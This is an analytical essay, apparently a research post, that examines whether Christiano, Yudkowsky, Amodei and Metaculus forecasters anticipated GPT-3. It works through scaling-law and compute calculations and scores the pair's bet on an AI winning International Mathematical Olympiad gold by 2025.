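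Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021, while it developed both GPT-2 and GPT-3. In September 2019 he and his colleagues published experiments that used people's judgments of GPT-2's writing to train it further. So he was taking language models seriously in public before GPT-3, but the experiments did not show what a model 100 times larger would do. In its paper on GPT-3, OpenAI thanks him and Geoffrey Irving, another researcher there, for early discussions about scaling language models. He may have made an impressive forecast in those discussions, but no public record of one has come up in the debate.

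| Statement or work | About language models? | Could GPT-3 have contradicted it? | Public before GPT-3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI may need no fundamentally new ideas (2016) | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Slightly weaker AI will come before incredibly powerful AI (2018) | No | No | Yes |
| Past AI applications depended relatively little on key insights (2018) | No | Only if GPT-3 had needed a new one | Yes |
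| Usefulness will probably grow steadily (2018) | No | Yes, if GPT-3 had suddenly been very valuable | Yes |
| Undecided whether understanding "clicks" (2018) | No | No | Yes |
| Training GPT-2 on human judgments (2019) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discussions about scaling at OpenAI | Yes | Possibly | No |

His job also makes his lack of surprise harder to interpret. An OpenAI employee in early 2020 could have known how large the next model would be and how smaller versions were performing, and so might have been unsurprised by GPT-3 in May without having foreseen anything in 2018.

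### The bets he listed

When Yudkowsky told him to put forecasts on record, Christiano replied with a list of past bets and future expectations. He said he had made some money by predicting that AI was undervalued and that investment in it would rise a lot in the short term. But in the September conversation he mentioned that he had moved his money from the chipmaker Nvidia into other semiconductor companies, which had risen 50% over the previous year while Nvidia rose 70%.

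Christiano also counted his career as a bet. He loved theory and thought it extremely important, but had spent years on practical machine learning because he expected deep learning to matter. This is good evidence of what he believed about deep learning in general, but much weaker evidence of what he expected from GPT-3, since many people who made the same career choice were surprised by it.

The item most relevant to GPT-3 was his forecast of how developers would train powerful AI over the next ten years. He thought they would mostly train it to imitate human behaviour over short periods, then adjust it using a much smaller amount of feedback on longer tasks. He said he had long predicted this and had become interested in language models because of it. GPT-3 closely fits the first half of the forecast, because predicting the next word of a text is a way of imitating the person who wrote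 it. His 2019 work with GPT-2 also used imitation followed by human feedback, which partly confirms that he had similar ideas before GPT-3. That work does not show whether he expected a model trained by imitation alone to do arithmetic or learn from examples in its prompt.

In his remaining, longer-term forecasts, he expected massive training runs, though he thought developers could not keep scaling up at the current rate. He thought that in 10 to 20 years scaling would produce human-level behaviour on short tasks, in models with between 10¹² and 10¹⁶ parameters. GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10¹¹, about a sixth of the lower figure. He published these numbers in 2021, but if he had held the same view in 2019, he would have expected GPT-3 to be impressive but well below human level.

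He added that none of this seemed bold to him. It was bold compared with market forecasts or elite opinion, but he didn't know what to do with that comparison. He understood how to compare forecasters with each other much better than how to judge one alone.

### When he expects jumps

Christiano's view allows for some jumps. He expects large improvements to be easier where people have spent little money, because many cheap improvements are still available and a newcomer with a big budget can make them all at once. Where competitors have already spent a lot, they will have found most of these. He expects companies to spend enormous sums on every relevant kind of AI before takeoff, so he thinks large jumps will be unlikely by then.

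Christiano used this to explain AlphaGo. Individual programmers had been setting the standard in computer Go, so a large laboratory could get several years ahead when it took up the problem. Yudkowsky objected that many companies were already investing billions in better software at the time. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the log of their conversation on 20 September 2021, Christiano answered that spending on software in general is a poor guide to how easily someone can make progress in Go, which had received extremely little investment. He also asked Yudkowsky to predict whether neural networks had produced a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs. Chess would be a useful comparison because programmers had put much more work into it.

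Applying the argument to GPT-3 requires deciding which spending to count. Christiano estimated that companies were spending about $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021. Gwern, in a separate argument, supposed that OpenAI would have put about $10 million into a model like GPT-3, a thousandth of that amount. GPT-3 was a small project compared with all AI research, a well-funded field, so Christiano should have expected only a small jump. But it cost much more than earlier language models, and on that comparison his view would have allowed a bigger jump.

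The sizes of earlier models give a rough idea of how unusual the increase was. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 lists models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters that other developers built after GPT-2. The largest model therefore grew from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion in February 2020, a factor of about 11 in a year. At that rate, the step from 17 to 175 billion would have taken

log(175 / 17) / log(17 / 1.5) ≈ 0.96 years

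GPT-3 appeared about three and a half months after the 17-billion-parameter model, so it was roughly eight months early by this measure. Parameters are a poor guide to ability, and a trend based on one year is fragile, but other developers were clearly scaling up too. This supports Christiano's claim that somebody usually builds a slightly weaker version first. The tenfold increase in parameters from the 17-billion model to GPT-3 fits less well with a more specific argument in his 2018 essay. He wrote that if somebody can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train a weaker but very profitable one.

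Christiano's argument from spending could explain a big jump as the result of a sudden rise in spending on a neglected approach, and a small one as ordinary progress. He also told Yudkowsky that he is surprised when research produces much more value than it cost, but not when it produces far less, or even when it produces ten times its cost in an example picked because it worked well. If GPT-3 cost $10 million, it would have needed to be worth well over $100 million to count clearly against him, and nobody in the thread estimated its value.

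Christiano had a reason to expect bigger jumps in neglected fields, and he applied it to Go as well, so he wasn't necessarily bending his view to fit GPT-3. He also said his view would be more like Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. But his theory left so much room for a model like GPT-3 that its arrival is weak evidence for the theory. A fairer test would be a field where companies had already spent heavily, with an agreed measure of progress and a record of the spending.

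### Was scaling enough?

Christiano saw GPT-3 as a continuation of an existing trend, but the trend also depended on the transformer. In September, Yudkowsky asked whether adding transformers to graphs of progress would produce a jump. Christiano didn't think the jump would be large compared with the gains from larger models and other design improvements, though he had only one graph in mind.

Gwern challenged this in the comments on a later conversation. Before transformers, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. Gwern thought that almost nobody had trained a recurrent network with more than 100 million parameters, because beyond that size they stopped making good use of extra computing power. He imagined OpenAI spending $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seeing it fail, and everyone concluding that the field had matured. Christiano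 replied that Gwern couldn't know this just from what had happened. Researchers were already adding attention, the central mechanism of transformers, to recurrent networks when transformers appeared, and might have found another way forward.

The size of the improvement is hard to estimate. Another commenter tried to calculate it from the translation results in the original transformer paper, and got results ranging from no speed-up to a speed-up of more than 300 times, depending on the method.

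The timing of an invention may matter as much as the size of the improvement it brings. If researchers had invented transformers in 2020 instead of 2017, somebody might have gone straight from the limit Gwern described, 100 million parameters, to GPT-3's 175 billion. That 1,750-fold increase would have made the same model look like an enormous jump. Christiano accepted that something like this could produce a fast takeoff. His example was a world in which existing methods stop improving at 10²⁵ operations while researchers have 10³⁰ available, and a new method suddenly makes the extra computing power useful. He thought transformers were a bad example because older methods began to struggle at roughly the scale people were using. He also expected larger fields to progress more smoothly, and most of the possible increase in computing power to have happened before the decisive period.

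Yudkowsky doubted that companies would be so efficient. In a follow-up to the September conversation, he borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could know but few do. He argued that Christiano's view leaves no room for a secret about how to build very powerful AI, because it implies that nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before somebody else had spent $100 million. OpenAI's confidence in scaling looks like a small secret of this kind, since other companies could have afforded GPT-3 and did not build it. Christiano listed laboratories' failure to invest in scaling among the observations that seemed to support Yudkowsky, although he thought the evidence on the other side was stronger. Still, the secret gained OpenAI only a year or two of progress on the Penn Treebank.

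Cotra and Shulman also read the recent history of AI as fairly gradual. Cotra explained Christiano's view by saying that new things first appear as small, unimpressive prototypes, such as GPT-1 or the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and have large effects only after much more investment. On this account, the decisive first step towards transformative AI has already happened, and GPT-3 is part of the long development that follows. Shulman did not mention GPT-3, but he thought it significant that AI was mastering so much language and mathematics with far less computing power than a human brain. If these abilities appear bit by bit in systems much smaller than a brain, there is less reason to expect them to appear all at once when AI reaches human scale.

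Yudkowsky replied that people can always fit an event into a grand trend afterwards. His example was the Wright brothers, whose machine flew when earlier ones had not. He doubted that anyone at the time could have predicted this by studying the history of travel.

### Who should have made the forecast?

Yudkowsky wanted people to predict results like GPT-3, and he told Christiano that doing so did not require the two of them to find a disagreement first. If Christiano thought the future was more predictable than Yudkowsky did, Yudkowsky said, he could write down what he expected over the next five years, and he would deserve credit for being right even where they agreed.

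Christiano thought forecasts like these were hard to interpret without someone to compare them with. Suppose he gives each of 20 surprising events a 5% chance and two of them happen. He expected one, so he did slightly worse than he hoped, but that says nothing about whether anyone should listen to Yudkowsky instead. If Yudkowsky had given each event 20%, he would have expected four. Assuming the events are independent, the odds shift by

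(0.05 / 0.20)² × (0.95 / 0.80)¹⁸ ≈ 1.4

in Christiano's favour. With both sets of forecasts, a result that was disappointing for him still turns out to be slight evidence for his view.

He therefore offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky claimed that reality kept surprising gradualists, so Christiano thought he should be able to name a subject on which they would disagree. Yudkowsky didn't see why, since he could believe that gradualists had been surprised in the past without knowing which of their current forecasts was wrong. Christiano said he was eager to bet largely because this accusation frustrated him, and that if betting wasn't a good use of time, he had been wrong to claim the epistemic high ground.

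Cotra suggested that they settle part of the dispute by choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would rise above the trend for larger models within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the principle but doubted that they could agree on terms. He imagined pointing to a trend that he thought supported his view and Christiano adopting the same trend as his own forecast. Both men thought their views fitted the present world well, and both would predict the near future by extending the available trend lines.

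This is an obstacle to betting, and it also undermines what both of them said about GPT-3. If they would have extended the same line in 2019, GPT-3's position on that line can't show that either had the better view. Christiano's offer to bet was a good way to get evidence about later events, but it came too late to show what he had expected from GPT-3.

Barnett held that a missing forecast counts against a view only if its supporters had predicted something else. By that standard, the lack of a forecast doesn't show that Christiano was wrong, though he gets no credit for being right. Harris went further and treated the missing forecasts as evidence against gradualism, arguing that anyone able to make such valuable forecasts would have made them.

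Harris's argument leaves out any such predictions that people made privately. A company that knows what a larger model will be able to do has good reason to build it and little reason to tell its competitors. Harris partly recognised this in his caveat about OpenAI's decision to bet on size. He suggested that Christiano, who worked there at the critical time, might deserve some credit for the decision, though he had never seen Christiano claim it. He accepted that this would weaken his argument. The decision shows that somebody at OpenAI expected a larger model to be worth the cost, and Yudkowsky was willing to give Dario Amodei, who led research there, credit for having said so in advance.

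## Who did forecast it: Amodei, the scaling laws and Metaculus

Yudkowsky wrote that Amodei "clearly called it in advance", but he didn't say where or when. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he was more cautious and said that Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction" about GPT-3. Nobody outside OpenAI can check forecasts that stayed inside it, so the credit Amodei deserves depends on what he and his colleagues had published by May 2020.

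### What OpenAI had said by May 2020

In May 2018, Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published an analysis called "AI and Compute". AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes its main finding, that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. The total increase was more than 300,000-fold, compared with 12-fold under Moore's law. The analysis showed that developers were willing to use far more computing power than before, but it did not predict what a language model would learn as a result.

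A second publication, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, came much closer. It appeared in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured how prediction error falls as models grow, and concluded that language models would keep improving as they got larger. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and the paper credits Amodei, one of its ten authors, with guidance throughout the project.

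The rest of the evidence was private at the time. Amodei has since said in interviews that in 2017 he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that computing power and data matter more than clever techniques. Ngo remembered Christiano being optimistic about language when he visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018, though he didn't know how far along GPT-2 was by then. Kaplan and colleagues also thank Christiano and Cotra for discussions and comments on drafts. This makes it easier to believe that GPT-3 didn't surprise Christiano, but other people made the forecast.

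OpenAI published its expectations about few-shot learning only alongside the results. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* calls it "plausible" that this ability would grow strongly with scale, and describes training GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. GPT-2 had given little reason for confidence, since it correctly answered only 4% of the factual questions in Natural Questions. GPT-3 answered 29.9% correctly with examples in the prompt. If OpenAI had published the hypothesis before training GPT-3, it would have been the best answer to Gwern's challenge to name someone who had foreseen few-shot learning.

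### A law for prediction error

The idea that neural networks improve predictably is older than the OpenAI paper. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) traces it to Joel Hestness and colleagues, then at Baidu, whose 2017 paper found predictable improvement across several kinds of task. The 2025 paper credits Kaplan and colleagues with the first systematic study of how language models' error depends on model size, data and computing power.

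The two groups disagreed about how much training text larger models need. According to Kaplan and colleagues, Hestness's results implied that the text must grow faster than the model, while their own implied that it could grow more slowly, in proportion to model size raised to the power 0.74. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so a developer making that jump would have needed more than 117 times as much text under the first estimate, but only about 34 times as much under the second. Someone who trusted the 2017 paper could therefore have expected larger models to perform better and still thought it would be hard to find enough text to train one of GPT-3's size.

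The law most useful for forecasting GPT-3 relates error to computing power:

L = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the model's loss, the average of −ln p over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. C is the computing power used in training, assuming that the developer uses it efficiently and chooses the best model size for that amount. Its unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. C₀ and α are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. C₀ is about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days and sets the height of the curve, while α is about 0.050 and sets how steeply it falls.

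Because α is so small, it takes a large increase in computing power to reduce the loss slightly. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. The relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The researchers found that this line fitted their data over eight orders of magnitude of computing power, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

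The line can't stay straight forever, so a more general version of the law adds a constant for the loss that even a perfect model couldn't avoid. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that different experiments produce different slopes, so such a law is a local summary of results rather than a universal theorem. Nobody had a good explanation of why the loss of language models follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* still described that question as unresolved five years after GPT-3. In early 2020 the main reason to expect the law to hold for a much larger model was that it had held for the models tested so far.

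### Checking the law against GPT-3

To use the law, we need to know how much computing power GPT-3 took. Training requires about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and roughly four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens,

C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations ≈ 3,650 petaflop/s-days

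The law published in January then gives

L ≈ (3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,650)^0.050 ≈ 1.76 nats per token

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* plots its training results with a slightly different curve, L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, which gives a loss of 1.73. OpenAI did not say whether it fitted that curve before or after training the largest model, so it is safer to treat only the January curve as a forecast. The gap between 1.76 and 1.73 means little because the two papers tested their models on different text.

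OpenAI reported that extending the trend by another factor of 100 in computing power produced "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law. The January 2020 scaling law gives a loss of 2.22 at a hundredth of GPT-3's computing power, and beyond that point the loss could have departed from the law.

| Over the last hundredfold increase in computing power | Loss at GPT-3's scale |
|---|---|
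| The law continues | 1.76 |
| α falls to half its value | 1.98 |
| Improvement stops | 2.22 |

The result was close to the first row. The forecast was also riskier than it looks, because Kaplan and colleagues had worked out where their own law should fail. In efficient training, the amount of data grows only slowly as the computing budget grows, so at some point the loss predicted from computing power falls below the lowest loss that this amount of data should allow. They put this point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, and warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. In January 2020 they still described it as many orders of magnitude away. By May, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with more than a third of that computing power. This was well inside the range of uncertainty, so a clear bend in the line at GPT-3's scale would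 not have contradicted the paper.

The scaling-law forecast is the best in the dispute. It was public and gave a number, and a result far from that number could have refuted it. But it included no probability, so it can't receive a log score. It was also conditional, because it predicted the loss for any amount of computing power but not who would use that much or when.

It also did not predict which abilities would appear at a loss of 1.76. The researchers acknowledged this gap, writing that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared it to economic growth, which can look steady without revealing the particular inventions behind it. Gwern made much the same complaint about Barnett's graph almost two years later.

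### Sceptics and enthusiasts

Christiano mentioned pessimists who expected the trends to break, but did not name any. At least one group published this view shortly before GPT-3. In April 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues cited results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must use the whole of a passage to guess its last word. Doubling model size, from about 8 billion to 17 billion parameters, had raised the best score by only 1.5 percentage points. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

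Their own figure makes a useful baseline. Going from 17 to 175 billion parameters takes

log₂(175 / 17) ≈ 3.4 doublings

At 1.5 points per doubling, the best LAMBADA score should have risen from 68% to about 73%. GPT-3 reached 76.2% without examples, or 2.4 points per doubling, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports 86.4% when the prompt included examples in a fill-in-the-blank format. GPT-3's training data included some of the test passages, though OpenAI's checks suggested that this made a negligible difference. These results showed within two months that Bisk and colleagues were wrong about whether more scale would still bring gains on this test, but they can't settle the broader argument that text alone is not enough to teach a machine everything people mean by language.

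Gwern took the other side. In 2019 he was training versions of GPT-2 to write poetry, and he took the model more seriously than most people did. But his best-known essay on the scaling hypothesis was a response to GPT-3, so it can't count as a forecast. When he challenged Barnett in 2021 to name someone who had foreseen few-shot learning, he didn't name himself. If he expected larger models to be much better, he was right about the direction, as were Kaplan and colleagues, who also published a curve showing how loss falls with scale.

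### The Metaculus questions

Barnett looked for forecasts that depended less on anyone's memory. He thought Metaculus users tended to agree with Christiano's picture of AI progress, so their forecasts offered a loose test of Yudkowsky's claim that people with that view are taken by surprise. He warned that the data were too sparse to support many inferences, and that it was unclear which measure would have counted as predicting GPT-3.

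Several relevant questions from before GPT-3 are still on the site.

| Question | Opened | Community forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019? | 19 January 2019 | Median 39.6 | 50.1 |
| AI trained with Avogadro's number of operations before the end of 2019? | 17 January 2019 | 70% | No |
| One language model averaging at least 90% on SuperGLUE by May 2020? | 9 August 2019 | 85% | No |
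| Deep learning model with 100 trillion parameters before 2026? | 22 February 2020 | 90% (final forecast) | Yes |

On the Penn Treebank question, Barnett noted that forecasters had expected too much progress. He blamed this mostly on how the question defined the result, citing a post-mortem by Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher. The definition matters even more than that suggests, because it apparently excluded models trained on outside text. Without that rule, BERT-Large-CAS's 31.3 would have counted. The median on Metaculus is almost exactly halfway between that score and the official result in information terms:

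log₂(50.1 / 39.6) ≈ log₂(39.6 / 31.3) ≈ 0.34 bits per word

The forecasters were too optimistic by 0.34 bits under one rule and too pessimistic by the same amount under the other. Only 33 people took part, and the community put a quarter of its probability on scores below about 35.5. We can't tell from this question whether people who followed language models expected too much or too little.

Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019) asked whether any training run would use that many operations, about 6.02 × 10²³, before the end of 2019, and none did. GPT-3 later used 3.15 × 10²³, about half the target. Forecasters who said yes in early 2019 were expecting a larger training run than GPT-3's, and sooner.

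They may have been relying on the trend in "AI and Compute". DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had used about 1,800 petaflop/s-days in late 2017. If the record had kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would have grown about 380-fold in the next 30 months, to nearly 700,000. GPT-3 used about 3,650, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Of Amodei's two public contributions, the law relating loss to computing power held up well, but anyone who extended the trend in computing power would have expected the largest training run by May 2020 to use far more than GPT-3 did.

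In Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019), forecasters gave an 85% chance that some model would average 90% by then on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The best fine-tuned model listed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* averaged 89.0, so the forecasters narrowly missed. GPT-3 averaged only 71.8, using examples in its prompt and no further training.

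The two yes-or-no forecasts that failed get log scores of −1.74 and −2.74. Someone who gave each question a 50% chance would have scored −1 both times, beating the community by a total of about 2.5 bits, or a factor of 5.6. Two questions are very little evidence, but both errors came from expecting AI to advance faster than it did, which doesn't fit well with the idea that forecasters like these were too complacent before GPT-3.

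Barnett's last piece of evidence was that Metaculus had anticipated a large rise in parameter counts in early 2020. He linked to a question, probably the one he had opened himself that February. Barnett (2020), in *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?*, set a target nearly 6,000 times the size of the largest language model then in existence, which had 17 billion parameters. Language models had grown about elevenfold in the year before. At that rate they would have reached 100 trillion parameters in

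log(5,900) / log(11.3) ≈ 3.6 years

or around September 2023, more than two years before the deadline. Merely extending the recent trend would have justified a confident yes, and Metaculus resolved the question that way in March 2022. The 90% in the table is the community's final forecast, though, so it includes whatever people learned from GPT-3 and later models. It can't show what they expected in February 2020.

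The question also counted sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token and can therefore grow much larger with the same compute. GPT-3 is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. On a separate question limited to dense models, the community gave only a 15% chance of 100 trillion parameters before 2026. People who forecast huge parameter counts were therefore not necessarily forecasting huge dense models like GPT-3.

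*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, later examined 237 notable systems. It found that model size had grown ten times faster since 2018 than before, and that it had jumped about tenfold after 2020. A forecaster in early 2020 could already have seen the faster growth, but the jump would have been harder to predict from the earlier figures.

Barnett also looked at AlphaFold 2, the protein program on Yudkowsky's list of surprises. Since early 2019, Metaculus users had put the chance of a breakthrough in predicting protein structures by 2031 at more than 80%, although AlphaFold 2 didn't strictly meet the question's definition. Barnett granted that AlphaFold 2 had probably come sooner than those users expected. If the chance was the same every year, 80% over twelve years implies about 24% over the first two. By that estimate, AlphaFold 2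 was a moderate surprise, comparable with AlphaGo.

More data exist than Barnett cited. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* mentions a separate series of AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020, which top forecasters and AI safety experts answered away from the main site. Of these, 34 had resolved. The tournament came later, and Open Philanthropy found no general tendency in it to expect too much or too little progress, though the pattern changed when it separated the questions by category. The community's overall record in the tournament is reasonable, but it dates from after GPT-3, when forecasters had already seen what scaling could do.

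### Which view of takeoff gets the credit?

When Ngo asked how strongly GPT-3 supported Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's, Yudkowsky said it was "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", which seemed close to Christiano's. He gave Amodei's advance prediction as the reason. This is a fair concession, and it goes further than his remarks about people whom GPT-3 had surprised.

GPT-3 did not convince Yudkowsky that a developer could extend the same design to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, train it on 10¹³ samples and get human-level performance. Such a model would be about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, and 300 times the size by which Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling law to have broken down. The law can't support a forecast that far out, so Yudkowsky could accept everything OpenAI had shown by 2020 and still doubt that scaling would be enough. Christiano's forecast of human-level behaviour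 on short tasks also needed support beyond the scaling law.

The success of the law counts most heavily against people who expected scaling to stop working. How much of this carries over to takeoff depends on how closely the two questions are connected, and some invented numbers show how quickly the evidence weakens. Suppose people who trusted scaling gave a 90% chance that GPT-3's loss would stay on the line, and people who distrusted it gave 20%. The result favours the first group by a factor of 4.5. Now suppose that 60% of those who expect a gradual takeoff trusted scaling, compared with 40% of those who expect a sudden one. The probability of the result is then

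gradual: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

sudden: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

and the odds shift towards gradual takeoff by a factor of only 1.3. To get much more than this, nearly everyone on one side would have to have trusted scaling and nearly everyone on the other to have doubted it. Yudkowsky doesn't fit that pattern, since he thought trends might continue or break.

The paper that made the forecast gives some support to both sides. Its smooth curve is what Christiano would expect of a well-studied quantity, while its warning about sudden qualitative changes is compatible with Yudkowsky's view.

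Another reason not to credit Christiano with Amodei's success is that the two men worked at the same laboratory, and Christiano commented on the scaling paper before it came out. If their views were similar, they may have formed them from the same unpublished results. One correct forecast from that group is evidence that its members understood language models well. It would be better evidence about takeoff if Amodei had also said in advance how quickly he expected those models to change the world, and if Yudkowsky had given a different answer.

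## Forecasts made after GPT-3 that have since come due

The dispute over who had expected GPT-3 led Yudkowsky and Christiano to make forecasts that could be checked later. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano offered bets about 2025, largely to make it clearer afterwards whether the results vindicated Yudkowsky. He said Yudkowsky was welcome to make a counterprediction, but couldn't later claim to have been proved right without one. Christiano also predicted that Nvidia would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI, and was happy to use the chip manufacturer TSMC as the comparison. That forecast failed badly. Over the next four years, Nvidia's share price rose about eightfold while TSMC's roughly doubled.

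### How the olympiad became the test

In the November 2021 comment thread, Yudkowsky suggested that machine theorem proving might improve suddenly. He suspected that progress required a key idea as well as more money, just as Go programs had needed the combination of neural networks and tree search. He wrote that he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines in 2023 and success in 2024 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils.

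Christiano put the chance of an AI succeeding at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024 at about 1%, then perhaps 2%, and the chance by the end of 2025 at under 4%. A commenter mentioned that Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that an AI would meet the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build a gold-medal AI, by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled that figure to "at least 16%". He described the early signs they now had as a "pretty bare portfolio", with one for each view: large increases in world output for Christiano's and quick success at the olympiad for his own.

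Christiano then went through the olympiads of 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do. He had remembered gold medals usually requiring five of the six problems, but four were enough in more years than he had thought. He judged success unlikely in four of the ten years, tough but possible in another four, and imaginable in two. An AI would also get several tries, one of which might fall in an easy year. He raised his forecast for gold to 8% and kept his forecast for solving the hardest problem at 4%.

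Christiano (2022) set the terms of the bet that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, after OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved two olympiad problems. The bet was on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano emailed Yudkowsky about the post and from then on treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

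They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Christiano could make a surprising prediction too, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky had named three events that he thought more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, a four-year doubling of the world economy, and $10 trillion spent on training one model. Christiano accepted only the doubling. He didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought the $10 trillion training run would come only after people had faced the danger from AI.

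### From silver in 2024 to gold in 2025

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. The score nearly matched Yudkowsky's scenario of success in 2024, but the systems exceeded the time limit, taking up to three days on some problems. Another point would not have won him the bet. Christiano had also said in advance that a bronze or silver medal, to which he gave perhaps a 20% chance, would not surprise him and that he would give Yudkowsky no credit for one.

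Some traders on Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* then argued about whether a newer model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems late. Christiano answered that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Shortly before that contest, he posted detailed conditions on the market's page. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it would get no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or run it a hundred times and report the best attempt. Around that time, the market's probability of a gold medal was 45%.

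OpenAI then announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. According to OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, whom Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in natural language. The five solutions were worth 35 points, the minimum for gold that year. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind, whose model also scored 35, waited until the following Monday.

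OpenAI relied on three former medallists, not the olympiad's organisers, to mark its proofs, so its gold is the company's own claim. The olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers, and the olympiad's president confirmed the score. One qualifying AI was enough to settle the bet. A commenter under Christiano's post reports that the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming", and Manifold lists the resolution date as 9 December 2025.

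### One bit for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8% give a difference in log score of

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

in Yudkowsky's favour, which is what Christiano had said in advance he would concede. Measured against Christiano's earlier 4%, it would be two bits.

| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Probability | Log score | Compared with Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, before looking at past problems | 4% | −4.64 | 2.00 bits worse |
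| Christiano, final | 8% | −3.64 | 1.00 bit worse |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | −2.64 | |
| A commenter under the 2022 post | 30% | −1.74 | 0.91 bits better |
| Manifold, after an early trade | 40% | −1.32 | 1.32 bits better |

The 8% is the fairer figure because Christiano revised his forecast within the same discussion, before anyone had bet on it. The 4% shows how far off his first intuition was. I would not make much of the two forecasts that beat Yudkowsky's. The commenter offered only an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people think, and a single trade had just moved the new market from 58% to 40%. Still, Yudkowsky's forecast wasn't especially bold. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%, though he guessed that most AI academics would have been on his side. He was uneasy about the bet because he would have preferred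 Yudkowsky to take the more unusual position.

The Metaculus forecast doesn't belong in the table because its conditions were stricter. The Grand Challenge required developers to publish their AI as open source before the contest, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind did so. Yudkowsky noticed this requirement in 2021 and excluded it from his forecast.

His own wording causes a smaller problem. He had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano required an AI built before the olympiad. Christiano wrote in 2025 that he would have given perhaps 10% if developers had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of that year. On those terms Yudkowsky's lead would be

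log₂(0.16 / 0.10) ≈ 0.68 bits

The result met the stricter terms. If Yudkowsky meant the looser ones, his probability for the stricter event should have been somewhat below 16%, and crediting him with the full bit is slightly generous. But he had said *at least* 16%, and Christiano had urged him to state a higher number if he had one, so that he would gain more from a gold medal and lose more without one.

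If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, on Yudkowsky. He would have needed nearly eight such results to match what Yudkowsky gained from one. His gain would have been small because both thought a gold unlikely, which is how a log score should work.

One bit also does not mean that readers should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano first suggested that readers who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky double Christiano's weight for winning. A commenter objected that a factor of 1.05 would be more sensible, since neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. The bet tested a few hours of each man's thinking, and neither man's probability reflected most of their disagreement about AI.

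### The hardest problem

Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem included a rule for choosing that problem. It is normally problem 6, but it is problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics (roughly, problems about counting and arrangement) and problem 6 is algebra. He would have preferred to choose after seeing the problems, but thought it better to commit to a procedure.

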